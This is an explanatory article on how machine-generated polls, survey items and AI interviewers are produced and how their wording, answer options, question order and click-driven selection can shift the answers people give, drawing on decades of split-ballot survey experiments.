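# Machine-generated opinion questions and their influence on what people believe

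## Machine-written opinion questions and the ways a question can influence people

An opinion question asks people what they believe or favour. Pollsters and journalists used to write such questions by hand. Language models, the software behind chatbots, now write many of them, sometimes without anyone checking them before publication. A question is machine-generated if software produced its wording or answer options, even if a person checked them afterwards. Survey researchers have known for decades that wording can change the answers people give. It is harder to establish whether a question that appears only to ask can also change what people believe or what they regard as unsettled. Few experiments have tested machine-written polls directly. Most of the evidence concerns questions written by people, so applying it to machine-generated ones is an inference.

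Suppose a local news site reports that the town council will vote on raising property tax by 2 per cent to repair the roads, and software places a poll under the article. A neutral version might read: "Do you support or oppose the proposed 2 per cent rise in property tax to pay for road repairs?" The options are "Support", "Oppose" and "Not sure". A loaded version might read: "Should struggling families pay for the council's mismanagement of our roads?" The options are "Yes, they should pay" and "No, cut the waste first". The loaded poll contains three presuppositions, or claims it takes for granted: the council mismanaged the roads, it wastes money, and the families who would pay are struggling. Even the neutral poll mentions what the tax would pay for but not how much it would cost a household.

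### Where machine-written questions appear

The simplest machine-written opinion questions are polls beside articles. Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites, offers polls that software writes from a site's general subject or the text of its articles. According to Disqus' *Polls*, a help page for publishers, the polls sit above the comments next to an advertisement, and readers see the results for five seconds after they vote. Opinary (2019), a Berlin polling company, described an earlier system in which editors wrote a library of polls and software matched them with new articles. *UniPoll* (2023), a research system, generates polls from social media posts.

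A quiz might ask the same readers how much property tax has risen since 2015. The question has a correct answer, but the choice of starting year can make the rise look steep or slight. In *Quiz-Style Question Generation for News Stories*, Lelkes and two colleagues (2021) ran automatically generated news quizzes every week for two months and found that users generally considered them educational and enjoyable.

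Software can also draft survey items (the individual questions in a questionnaire) or conduct the whole interview. An AI interviewer might ask a resident about the tax and then ask follow-up questions based on the replies. Anthropic (2025), an AI company, described a tool in which a language model drafted questions from a research goal, human researchers edited the plan, and the model then adapted its questions during 10- to 15-minute interviews with 1,250 professionals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the company later interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries within a week.

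Gallup is testing AI telephone interviewers in pilots that cover more than half a million call attempts in seven languages. Marlar and Leon, in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, note that the system follows a script but has to interpret free speech, so it may treat two people who give identical replies differently. An AI interview therefore has no single wording that researchers can test for influence, though human interviewers vary too.

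Suggested questions reverse the roles, so that the reader asks and the software supplies the words. Under the tax article, a button might read "Why is the council short of money?" DeeperDive, a tool that the advertising company Taboola provides to news sites, suggests questions in this way. *Locally Sourced Chum* (2025), an article in the journalism magazine CJR, describes a DeeperDive widget at the top of a newspaper company's announcement of a deal with the AI firm Perplexity. The widget suggested that readers ask how the deal affects local journalism. USA Today readers have asked DeeperDive more than 25 million questions, according to Digiday's *Taboola's next act*. Taboola's chief executive told Digiday that prompts based on each reader's browsing history had raised use from under 1 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent.

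### A changed answer, a changed opinion and a changed public picture

Suppose the news site shows each tax poll to half its readers. Support is 52 per cent under the neutral wording and 31 per cent under the loaded wording. These figures show only that the recorded answers differ, not that the loaded poll turned a fifth of its readers against the tax.

A Cold War split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen halves of a sample got different versions of a questionnaire, shows how large such a difference can be. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, recount that 37 per cent of one half would allow communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73 per cent of that half would then admit the Russians. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive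 Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, separate pseudo-changes in attitude from real, lasting ones. They argue that a real change can occur when an earlier question leads someone to apply a norm whose relevance they had not seen before. Fair treatment of reporters on both sides could be such a norm, but one interview cannot show whether the extra question changed people's minds or only their answers.

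To show that opinions had changed, researchers would have to ask both groups the same neutral question later, away from the original poll, and find that the gap remained. A gap that lasts ten minutes may reflect only what is still fresh in people's minds. The comparison group is essential because people's answers change over time anyway. In the American panel data that Zaller and Feldman examined, people were asked about two typical issues twice, six months apart. Only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. A study without a comparison group could easily mistake these changes for influence.

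Perceived openness, the degree to which a person thinks a matter is unsettled or open to reasonable disagreement, needs its own measure. A resident may still support the tax after the loaded poll but now think the council's competence is in serious dispute.

A poll can change how other people see public opinion without changing any voter's mind. A councillor who sees "69 per cent say no" under the article may conclude that the town opposes the tax. To test for this effect, researchers would have to vary the percentages shown and ask viewers how much of the town they think supports the tax. Even the neutral poll can mislead the councillor, because readers choose whether to vote and those who do may not be representative of the town.

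### Random assignment and the size of an effect

If the loaded poll ran on one website and the neutral poll on another, a gap in support might come from differences between the sites' readers. Random assignment avoids this problem because it uses chance to determine who gets which version. The groups then resemble each other on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. If the gap is too large to be explained by chance, researchers can attribute it to the version of the poll. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* gives this as the reason researchers can interpret differences between groups in a survey experiment.

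*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,243 people to five versions of a survey on immigration and tariffs. One group answered only fixed-choice questions, and another also explained its answers in reply to a standard "why" question. Two groups had an AI interview as well as the fixed-choice questions, one before them and the other after. The last group had only the AI interview. This design let the researchers separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving them to an AI interviewer, and check whether the order of the interview and the questions mattered.

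Studies use different answer scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary:

effect in SD = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ SD of the answers

If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5, a shift of 0.3 points equals 0.2 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. For a yes-or-no question, the SD is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share saying yes. This is close to 0.5 when opinion divides evenly, so a gap of ten percentage points is about 0.2 SD. By this measure, the invented tax polls differ by a little over 0.4 SD, and the two halves of the reporters experiment differ by more than 0.7 SD.

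Studies need large samples to detect small effects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 SD at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study needs about 400 people in each of two groups. For an effect of 0.1 SD, it needs nearly 1,600 in each. The meaning of an effect size also depends on what was measured, because a shift of 0.4 SD in answers to a loaded poll is a much weaker finding than the same shift in opinions a month later.

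### Four stages of answering

Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), in *The psychology of survey response*, set out the model that most survey researchers now use. A person interprets the question (comprehension), recalls relevant material (retrieval), combines it into a view (judgement) and fits that view to the available answers (response). People often rush these steps, and the model is better treated as a list of points where influence can enter than as a proven sequence of mental events.

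Comprehension means working out what a question is about. Tourangeau and Rasinski tested how earlier questions affect this, using the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress. After a run of neutral questions, 12.5 per cent of respondents favoured the bill. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before it, 27.5 per cent did, apparently because they took it for an anti-inflation measure. Support did not rise in this way when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording explained the issue. Opinions on an obscure local tax may be open to the same influence. The loaded poll presents the tax as a question about the council's competence before the reader has considered any figures.

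At the retrieval stage, people recall only part of what they know. Framing means presenting a matter so that some considerations come to mind more readily than others. The phrase "struggling families" brings household bills to mind, while a mention of broken axles would bring potholes to mind. People's judgement then depends on how much weight they give each thing they recall and on the standard of comparison. A poll could accurately describe the same rise as the largest in ten years or as the price of a coffee a month.

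The answer options have their effect at the response stage. In the loaded poll, a resident who wants the roads repaired and thinks the council competent has no suitable button, because "Yes, they should pay" sounds callous and there is no "Not sure". Tourangeau and Rasinski note that people also edit their answers at this stage, to be consistent with earlier ones or to look good. The recorded answer can therefore change without any change in the reader's private judgement.

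### Answers as samples of what comes to mind

The political scientist John Zaller, working with Stanley Feldman, developed a fuller account of the retrieval stage. In their theory, most people have no ready-made opinion as specific as a typical survey question. They hold a mixture of considerations, defined as reasons for favouring one side of an issue. The theory has three axioms. First, most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. Second, they answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. Third, salience depends partly on chance, but recently used considerations are more likely to be salient.

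Suppose a resident holds as many reasons for the tax as against it, draws three at random, and answers with the majority. The chance of a "support" answer is 50 per cent. If the loaded wording makes each draw twice as likely to produce a reason against as a reason for, that chance falls to 7 in 27, or about 26 per cent, although the resident still holds the same reasons.

Zaller and Feldman looked for signs of this process in a 1987 American survey that asked people what went through their minds as they answered. When interviewers had people stop and think before answering, roughly 75 per cent expressed some conflict on each of three issues. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Among people who described their thoughts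 just after answering, the side their thoughts favoured correlated with their answers at about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that correlation may come from people justifying answers they had already given, and Zaller and Feldman say that it does not prove the thoughts caused the answers.

On this account, a question can have a large effect on answers but little effect afterwards, because the extra prominence it gives one consideration fades. A lasting effect is more plausible when the question introduces a consideration that is new to the person. A resident who first encounters the idea of mismanagement in the question may recall it the next time the council is in the news. This claim about lasting effects is an inference from the theory.

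Zaller developed these ideas in a 1992 book. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he judged its core model sound but thought the book had understated opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes. A resident with a settled dislike of every tax would probably give the same answer to both polls. The readers most open to influence are likely to be those with mixed feelings or little interest.

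### Deliberate, by-product and accidental influence

The loaded poll could come about in several ways. A group campaigning against the tax might instruct a language model to write it, which would be deliberate influence. The best-known human-written form of such influence is the push poll, which is political persuasion presented as a poll.

Influence can also be a by-product of seeking clicks. Disqus' *A new way to boost engagement inside your comment section* promotes automatic polls to publishers as a way to lengthen visits and add advertising space, and Disqus' *Early results are in* credits them with 41 per cent more comments and a 31 per cent gain in revenue. Taboola's *The GenAI Answer Engine Built for Publishers* similarly describes its suggested questions as "spark" questions that trigger engagement. Such companies need not care what readers believe about an issue, but if loaded wording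 attracts more clicks than neutral wording, software that learns from clicks will come to use it more often. The companies' figures show that polls attract activity, but not which wordings attract the most.

Polls with commercial aims can still be worded carefully. Opinary's *What makes a good question?* tells editors that good polls "frame the debate", while in The Audiencers' *The checklist to write engaging polls*, Opinary advises keeping questions neutral and placing opposing answers equally far from the centre.

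Questions can also influence people by accident, without any motive or reward. A model that summarises the tax article may take the word "mismanagement" from an angry resident's quotation and repeat it as fact. It may also ask a question that is inappropriate for the subject. In 2023, for example, an automated poll on Microsoft Start, a news service, invited readers to guess how a woman had died. Developers try to prevent some of this through instructions. Austin and colleagues told their AI interviewer not to ask leading questions or put words in people's mouths. Disqus lets moderators remove a poll only after it has been created.

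Readers of the loaded poll see the same words whether the influence was deliberate, a by-product or an accident, so there is no reason to expect the effect to differ. Identifying the cause requires other evidence. There might be evidence of deliberate influence in the instructions someone gave the model, and of by-product influence in what the system rewards. An accident may be undetectable in any single poll and become apparent only as a slant, a systematic lean in wording, answer options or choice of topics across many questions.

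## How software writes questions and where a slant can enter

Before a reader sees a machine-generated poll, software takes in a source text, picks a topic and sends an instruction to a language model. The model drafts the stem (the question itself) and the answer options. A filter or an editor may then reject the draft. The site places the poll on a page, and software that tracks clicks may show some wordings more often than others. Not every system includes all these steps, but a slant can enter at any of them. Some steps are much easier to check than others.

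### Source text, topic and instruction

A generated question takes most of its facts and many of its words from the source text. If the article about the road tax quotes three residents who oppose the rise and one who supports it, the model has more material for a hostile question than for a friendly one. An editor who compared the poll with the article would find nothing wrong because the wording matches. Factual errors can spread in the same way. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain made-up claims. A poll based on such an article could repeat a made-up claim as a presupposition, but this is an inference, since the finding is about articles, not polls.

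The same article could lead to a neutrally worded question about the tax, the state of the roads or the council's handling of money. If the software chose the council's competence week after week, an editor who approved polls one at a time would have no reason to object, and only an audit of topics across many polls would reveal the slant.

The instruction given to a model can introduce a slant through what it leaves out. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a tool for designing studies, has a model draft a new question when a critique finds something that a study fails to ask about. The instruction is to write one question that a participant can answer in seconds, avoid asking two things at once and measure only what is missing. None of its five rules mentions neutral wording or balanced options. One rule is to match the voice of the existing questions and phrase the options as they do. If the existing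 questions lean one way, a model that follows this rule will probably make the new one lean the same way. Readers of a published poll would not normally see the instruction, so only the people who wrote the instruction could notice the omission.

### What models draft

In *AI for Survey Design*, Fuchs, Haensch and Weber (2026) had five models draft survey items about work, living conditions, national politics and recent politics. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-oss-20B and two sizes of LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model was given three types of prompt: a zero-shot prompt, which states the task without examples; a role prompt, which gives the model a part to play; and a chain-of-thought prompt, which has it work through the task in steps. With 15 concepts to measure in each of the four domains, the design produced 900 items (5 × 3 × 4 × 15), of which 612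 were valid.

Chain-of-thought prompting gave the best results. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the larger LLaMA model wrote items of similar quality, although LLaMA's varied more. The team's poster, *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*, adds that GPT-oss-20B and the smaller LLaMA model failed to produce valid results. But if each model wrote 180 items, the other three could have supplied at most 540 of the 612 valid ones, so these two must have produced some.

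The prompt also changed the form of the questions. According to the poster, 90 per cent of items from chain-of-thought prompts had an introductory text, compared with 33 per cent from role prompts and 12 per cent from zero-shot prompts. In a poll about the road tax, any mention of struggling families or broken axles would probably go in the introduction. Chain-of-thought prompts, which scored highest, therefore also created the most opportunities for framing, though the scores do not show whether any introduction was slanted. An example item on the poster has five answer options, including a neutral one, but no "Don't know". A resident who had never heard of the tax would have to choose one of the five or skip the question.

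The questions a model is trained on also affect the questions it writes. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a 2026 task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues suspect that training data contain plenty of published question wordings but too few of the codebooks that document surveys. They cite work by Padgett and colleagues in which the mix of example questions used to train a model influenced the types of question it wrote. A model trained on polls written to attract clicks might therefore imitate them, but this is an inference.

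Software can also improve on human wording. Rothschild and colleagues cite *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (Adhikari and colleagues, 2025), in which people in the United States and South Africa rated model-adapted questions as clearer, more specific and slightly less biased than conventionally translated ones. Those ratings measure how biased the questions seemed to readers, and testing whether the questions also had less effect on answers would require a split-ballot experiment.

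### Why a high quality score does not show neutrality

Fuchs and colleagues scored the items with the Survey Quality Predictor (SQP), a free tool that estimates how well a question measures an attitude from the question's form and language. Felderer, Repke and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions*, explain the method behind it. In the underlying experiments, researchers measure several related opinions, each with several answer formats. They then use statistics to divide each answer into three parts:

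answer = opinion + effect of the answer format + random error

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that does not come from random error. Validity is the share of this remaining variation that comes from people's opinions and not from the format. GESIS's *What is SQP?*, a guide from the German social science institute that hosts the tool, gives the final step:

quality = reliability × validity

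A question's quality is its reliability multiplied by its validity, so a question with a reliability of 0.8 and a validity of 0.9 has a quality of 0.72. Felderer and colleagues built the current version of the scoring tool from 6,218 survey items whose quality researchers had already estimated, so it can score a new question without anyone answering it. Fuchs and colleagues report in a poster that scores in practice range from 0.2 to 0.7 and average 0.58.

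These measures all depend on how much answers vary from person to person, so a slant that moves everyone equally doesn't change them. If the word "mismanagement" lowered every reader's support for the tax by one point on a long scale, average support would fall by a point, but the differences between readers would stay the same, and so would reliability, validity and quality. Real wording effects are less uniform, but a badly loaded question can still measure something very consistently.

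SQP accounts for one feature related to slant, classing a question as balanced if it mentions both possible answers and unbalanced if it mentions only one. "Do you support or oppose making struggling families pay for the council's mismanagement?" would count as balanced despite its loaded wording. Felderer and colleagues note that their narrow definition of validity does not cover whether a question captures the intended concept, and they advise combining the predictions with an evaluation of content. A high score for an item about national politics is therefore not evidence that the item is politically neutral.

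### Filtering by a second model

A second model can check drafts before publication. Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, tested what an ordinary ChatGPT user could expect from such a check. In late 2023 they submitted 262 questions from three established surveys to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asking for up to five features of each question that might lead people to interpret it differently. Their prompts addressed the model as a survey design expert, a linguist or neither, and every question was tested with all three versions. They then sorted the comments into 11 types of problem, such as vague terms and leading wording.

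GPT-4 was 15 percentage points more likely than GPT-3.5 to flag leading or biasing wording. When addressed as a survey expert, the model made more comments about answer options and about questions that ask two things at once. When Metheney assessed the questions herself, her judgements matched ChatGPT's about 80 per cent of the time. In about 15 per cent of cases only ChatGPT found a problem, and in about 5 per cent only Metheney did.

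Some of ChatGPT's extra warnings were mistaken. It flagged one question for assuming that the respondent had no passport, because it did not account for an earlier question that had screened out passport holders. *ChatGPTest* (2024) describes a similar case, in which ChatGPT recommended a neutral tone for a question whose tone had no major fault. Editors who receive many mistaken warnings may start to ignore the valid ones.

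More recent research found the opposite problem, that GPT-4 missed many faults. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) applied a checklist of 27 possible faults to 118 draft questions written by master's students. On average, GPT-4 found 3.5 faults per question, the students found 6.3 in their own questions, and an experienced expert found 12.1. GPT-4 reported a fault in the answer options of 28 per cent of the questions, and the expert did so for 94 per cent. GPT-4 was also especially likely to miss sensitive wording and questions that imply a socially acceptable answer. The loaded tax poll has both kinds of weakness, since its "Yes" option sounds callous and it offers no "Not sure".

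The choice of model made a large difference. In a subset of 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 62 per cent of the risks of biased answers that the expert identified, while GPT-4 caught 21 per cent. But the expert's list is an imperfect standard. On the same subset, three experts agreed with one another on only about 72 per cent of decisions, and Roberts and colleagues caution that the main expert's high count may include false alarms.

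The checklist could miss a political slant even if applied perfectly. Its entry on inappropriate assumptions covers questions that do not fit the respondent, such as asking someone without a car how often they drive. The claim that the council mismanaged the roads is an assumption about the council, so a filter that followed the checklist literally might let it pass.

### Testing wordings on simulated respondents

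Some developers test draft questions on language models that answer as if they were members of the public. Rothschild and colleagues consider this useful for finding broken question sequences and ambiguous wording before a survey reaches people. They are much more cautious about replacing human answers with simulated ones. In several studies they review, simulated answers varied less than real ones. In one German study, simulated voters leaned towards the Green and Left parties.

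How a model responds to question format is a particular problem when using it to test wordings. People tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same habit by rephrasing two-way choices about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void, as yes-or-no questions. In English, every model moved towards "no". GPT-4o chose the second option, such as "void", in 37 per cent of cases when the question named both options, but answered "no" in 63 per cent when the question asked only whether the first option was right.

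Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but his counts for questions beginning "Do you disagree" suggest instead a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. Answering "no" to these questions means accepting the first option. GPT-4o accepted that option 2,129 times when the question named both options, but only 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed. The other four models showed the same pattern in English. Either way, the models did not behave like people, although Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish and used older models.

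Suppose an editor uses simulated readers to test whether "Should the council cut waste first?" attracts more agreement than a question that offers both sides. Human readers would probably lean towards "yes" on the first version, while simulated readers might lean towards "no". The test could then make a wording that inflates agreement seem harmless, or even seem to reduce agreement. This is an inference from Braun's legal examples, as he did not test opinion polls.

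Using more than 40 million simulated answers, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) found in *QSTN* that the structure of the questions and the method of obtaining answers both significantly affected how well the results matched human ones. Researchers are also trying to make simulated people more coherent. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) describes a test that compares both whole sets of answers and answers to single questions with human ones. A simulation used to test wordings also has to reproduce the difference between the answers people give to two versions of a question, not only match their answers to one version.

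If the same model writes a question and simulates the people who read it, the model's assumptions may go unchallenged. Rothschild and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on simulated respondents can shift question wording towards the model's assumptions and away from real populations. They advise researchers not to rely solely on language models to evaluate language models' work.

### Placement and selection by clicks

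A poll's position on the page can slant it. A headline about council waste above a neutral tax poll might affect answers much as the inflation questions did in Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiment, though that experiment used a block of questions, not a headline. A filter that receives only the poll's text cannot detect this. In Metheney and Yehle's experiment, ChatGPT sometimes commented, without being asked, that neighbouring questions could affect answers.

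Selecting questions by clicks can introduce a slant after every earlier check is complete. Suppose an editor approves both the neutral and the loaded tax polls, and the site shows one or the other 10,000 times a day. An answer is clicked by 4 per cent of readers who see the neutral poll and 6 per cent of those who see the loaded one. On the first day the software shows each poll 5,000 times, so the neutral wording gets 200 clicks and the loaded one gets 300. From then on, the software sets each wording's share of displays to match its share of the previous day's clicks.

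The ratio of loaded to neutral displays is therefore multiplied by 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, every day. The table also shows the result the site would publish if it combined the votes from both wordings, assuming the earlier levels of support of 52 per cent under the neutral wording and 31 per cent under the loaded one.

| Day | Share of displays with the loaded wording | Support for the tax in that day's combined votes |
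|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 60% | 37% |
| 4 | 77% | 34% |
| 7 | 92% | 32% |

Nobody chose the loaded wording for its slant, and the software had no information about slant. Recorded support fell by seven points in a week even though no reader changed their mind. A much smaller difference in click rates would have the same effect more slowly. If the loaded wording had a click rate of 4.4 per cent and the other wording 4 per cent, the loaded wording would reach about 94 per cent of displays by day 30, although chance would make its rise less smooth.

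The claim that a loaded wording can win this way is an inference from arithmetic. It assumes that loaded wording attracts more clicks, which may be true for only some subjects. If readers clicked the neutral version more often, the same rule would favour it. Developers could also prevent a loaded wording from winning by fixing the share of displays for each wording or by choosing on some basis other than clicks.

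Few people would be able to notice the change. The editor approved both wordings on the first day, and each reader sees only one. A report of total clicks would make the week look like a success, since daily clicks would rise from 500 to about 580. To detect the shift, someone would need a record of how often the site displayed each wording.

### Human review in current products

Companies that make survey tools generally describe machine-written questions as drafts for a person to check. SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, had added a question-writing feature by 2023, which its data science team presented in *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023). SurveyCTO, another survey software company, tells users in *8 checks you should do before using AI-generated survey questions* that such questions need thorough human review. *UnexpectedParrots* presents its drafted question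 to the study's owner as a suggestion.

Rothschild and colleagues consider it common to draft questions with a model, and think the risks are manageable, largely because an expert can read the whole questionnaire before it goes out. This only works if the expert reads carefully. They warn that a researcher who accepts a draft as "good enough" leaves a great deal up to the model.

Automatic polls on news sites, such as those from Disqus, can appear before anyone has read them. The *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) from Poynter, an American journalism institute, makes journalists responsible for everything they publish and commits them to trying to verify AI-generated material. It also allows material such as chatbot replies to appear without prior review, with a promise of clear safeguards, training on verified material and regular monitoring by editors. This provision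 would presumably cover automatic polls too.

Readers are unlikely to catch what weak review misses. Rothschild and colleagues describe an experiment by Hernandez and Nie in which people could not reliably tell machine-written personality questions from human-written ones. Publishers may not tell readers when they use AI. *AI use in American newspapers* reports that only five of 100 articles flagged as AI-written disclosed the use of AI.

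## How wording and answer options change the answers people give

The two invented tax polls differ in several ways, so a gap between their results would not show which difference caused it. Survey researchers have run split-ballot experiments since the 1940s, usually changing only one thing at a time. Some of the gaps they found are larger than the margins that decide most elections. People wrote all the questions in these experiments, so applying the results to machine-written polls is again an inference.

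### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 the researcher Donald Rugg published the classic experiment on question wording. One sample of Americans heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" A comparable sample heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Among people who gave an opinion, 75 per cent would not allow the speeches, but only 54 per cent would forbid them. The two answers seem to describe the same policy, since a government that does not allow a speech forbids it.

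Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s for their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In their 1974 survey, about 44 per cent would not allow the speeches and about 28 per cent would forbid them. Americans had become far more tolerant under either wording, yet a gap of 16 points remained. Questions about other subjects, such as X-rated films, produced smaller gaps.

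Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, traced the gap to indifferent people. Someone who does not care enough to ban the speeches, but does not want to endorse them either, says "no" to both questions. In Rugg's figures, 54 per cent would forbid the speeches and 25 per cent would allow them. If nobody would do both, the remaining 21 per cent would do neither, which is exactly the size of the gap. Hippler and Schwarz supported their explanation with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

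The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, varies from question to question. In *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), Holleman combined the experiments and found that people are generally more likely to answer "no" to a "forbid" question than "yes" to an "allow" question. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Holleman concluded from further experiments that people have similar attitudes whichever version they are asked, but translate them differently into the answer options. Someone mildly opposed to the speeches may answer "no" to the "forbid" question because "yes" sounds drastic.

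A news site could ask whether the council should ban lorries from the high street and truthfully report that most readers oppose a ban. If it instead asked whether the council should allow lorries there, it might truthfully report that most readers would not allow them.

### Welfare and assistance to the poor

The best-documented wording effect comes from the General Social Survey, an American survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Interviewers list public problems and ask about each, "are we spending too much, too little, or about the right amount". Since 1984, randomly chosen parts of the sample have heard different names for some items, for example "welfare" in one version and "assistance to the poor" in another.

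Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, reported that in 1985, 64.7 per cent of 762 people thought the country spent too little on assistance to the poor. Only 19.3 per cent of 719 people thought it spent too little on welfare. The difference is easy to calculate, but each percentage comes from a sample, so the difference needs a margin of error. Its standard error, the typical amount by which it would vary from one pair of samples to the next, is:

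standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people asked. The calculation runs as follows:

- Difference: 0.647 − 0.193 = 0.454, or 45.4 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.647 × 0.353 ÷ 762 + 0.193 × 0.807 ÷ 719) = 0.0227, or 2.3 points
- 95 per cent interval: 45.4 ± 1.96 × 2.27, or about 41 to 50 points

If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The formula assumes that the survey picked people independently, but the General Social Survey picks them in geographical clusters, which makes the estimates somewhat less certain. Even if clustering raised the variance by half, the interval would only widen to about 40 to 51 points, so chance cannot explain a gap of this size.

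The 1985 result was not unusual. Smith gathered surveys by several organisations and found that support for helping the poor exceeded support for welfare by an average of 39 points. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) then compared 11 pairs of wordings across 15 General Social Surveys with about 29,300 respondents. The welfare gap stayed between 38 and 47 points. The table shows the average gap in the share who said "too little" for seven of the pairs.

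| Wording with more support | Wording with less support | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | Welfare | 43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |
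| National defense | The military, armaments, and defense | 0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance, even with so many respondents. Changing the words does not always change the answers, and it is hard to predict when it will. "Assistance" appears in the more popular wording about poverty and in the less popular wording about cities.

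The welfare gap has lasted. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) reports that in 2018, 73.2 per cent of respondents said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while 23.6 per cent said it spent too little on welfare.

A common explanation for why the word "welfare" changed answers so much was that it served as a code word for race. Smith tested this by comparing answers to the spending questions with answers to questions about racial attitudes. He found that both wordings were about equally related to racial attitudes, so race could not easily explain the difference between them. In 1984, people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely than others to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to think so. The link between welfare and taxes disappeared in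 1985 but was significant in four of the six surveys Smith examined. He concluded that "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy as well as people in need. The evidence for the part about waste is indirect, because his data included no direct question about government waste.

### Agreement, order and answer options

Some effects, such as acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says), do not depend on loaded words. Schuman and Presser found that about 60 per cent of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, while about 57 per cent of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. The two shares add up to 117 per cent, so if the groups were alike, at least 17 per cent of people would have agreed with both of these contradictory statements. When a third group had to choose between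 individuals and social conditions, about 46 per cent chose individuals.

More readers will probably say the council wastes money if a poll asks whether they agree that it does than if the poll asks whether the council spends money well or badly. Software that drafts polls as agree-or-disagree statements would add this bias toward agreement to every topic it covered. Tests on simulated readers might not reveal the bias, because Braun found the opposite tendency in language models.

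The order of questions can change answers even when the wording stays the same. In the experiments with American and communist reporters and with the Monetary Control Bill, question order raised support for the second item. Schuman and Presser found the opposite effect when they asked whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to obtain a legal abortion. About 61 per cent said yes when this question came first, compared with about 48 per cent when it followed a question about a woman whose baby was likely to have a serious defect. More than 80 per cent approved of abortion in the case of a defect in either order. Perhaps not wanting more children seemed a weaker reason by comparison, or perhaps people took the question to exclude medical cases when it came second but not when it came first.

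The answer options offered also affect the results. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether they agreed that Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America. When the question did not mention having no opinion, about 50 per cent agreed, 35 per cent disagreed and 15 per cent volunteered that they did not know. When it did, about 39 per cent agreed, 23 per cent disagreed and 38 per cent said they had no opinion. The share agreeing among those with an opinion hardly changed, from 59 to 63 per cent, but the second version made the public look much less certain. Offering a middle option, such as keeping a law as it is, has a similar effect, and Schuman and Presser found that it usually raised the share choosing that option by 10 to 20 points.

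Both tax polls could therefore overstate the share of residents who have made up their minds. The loaded poll leaves out "Not sure", and although the neutral one includes it, readers with no opinion have little reason to answer.

Answer scales can also suggest what is normal. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues asked 132 German adults how much television they watched each day (*Response Scales*, 1985). One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", and the rest divided up longer times. Sixteen per cent of the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38 per cent of the second. People do not keep an exact count of their viewing, so they apparently assumed that the middle of the scale described the average viewer and placed themselves in relation to it.

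People given the low scale, which made their own viewing look heavy, also went on to rate television as more important in their leisure time than people given the high scale did. This goes further than most wording experiments because the answer options changed a judgement about something the question didn't ask about. The researchers measured that judgement in the same interview, so the experiment does not show that the change lasted.

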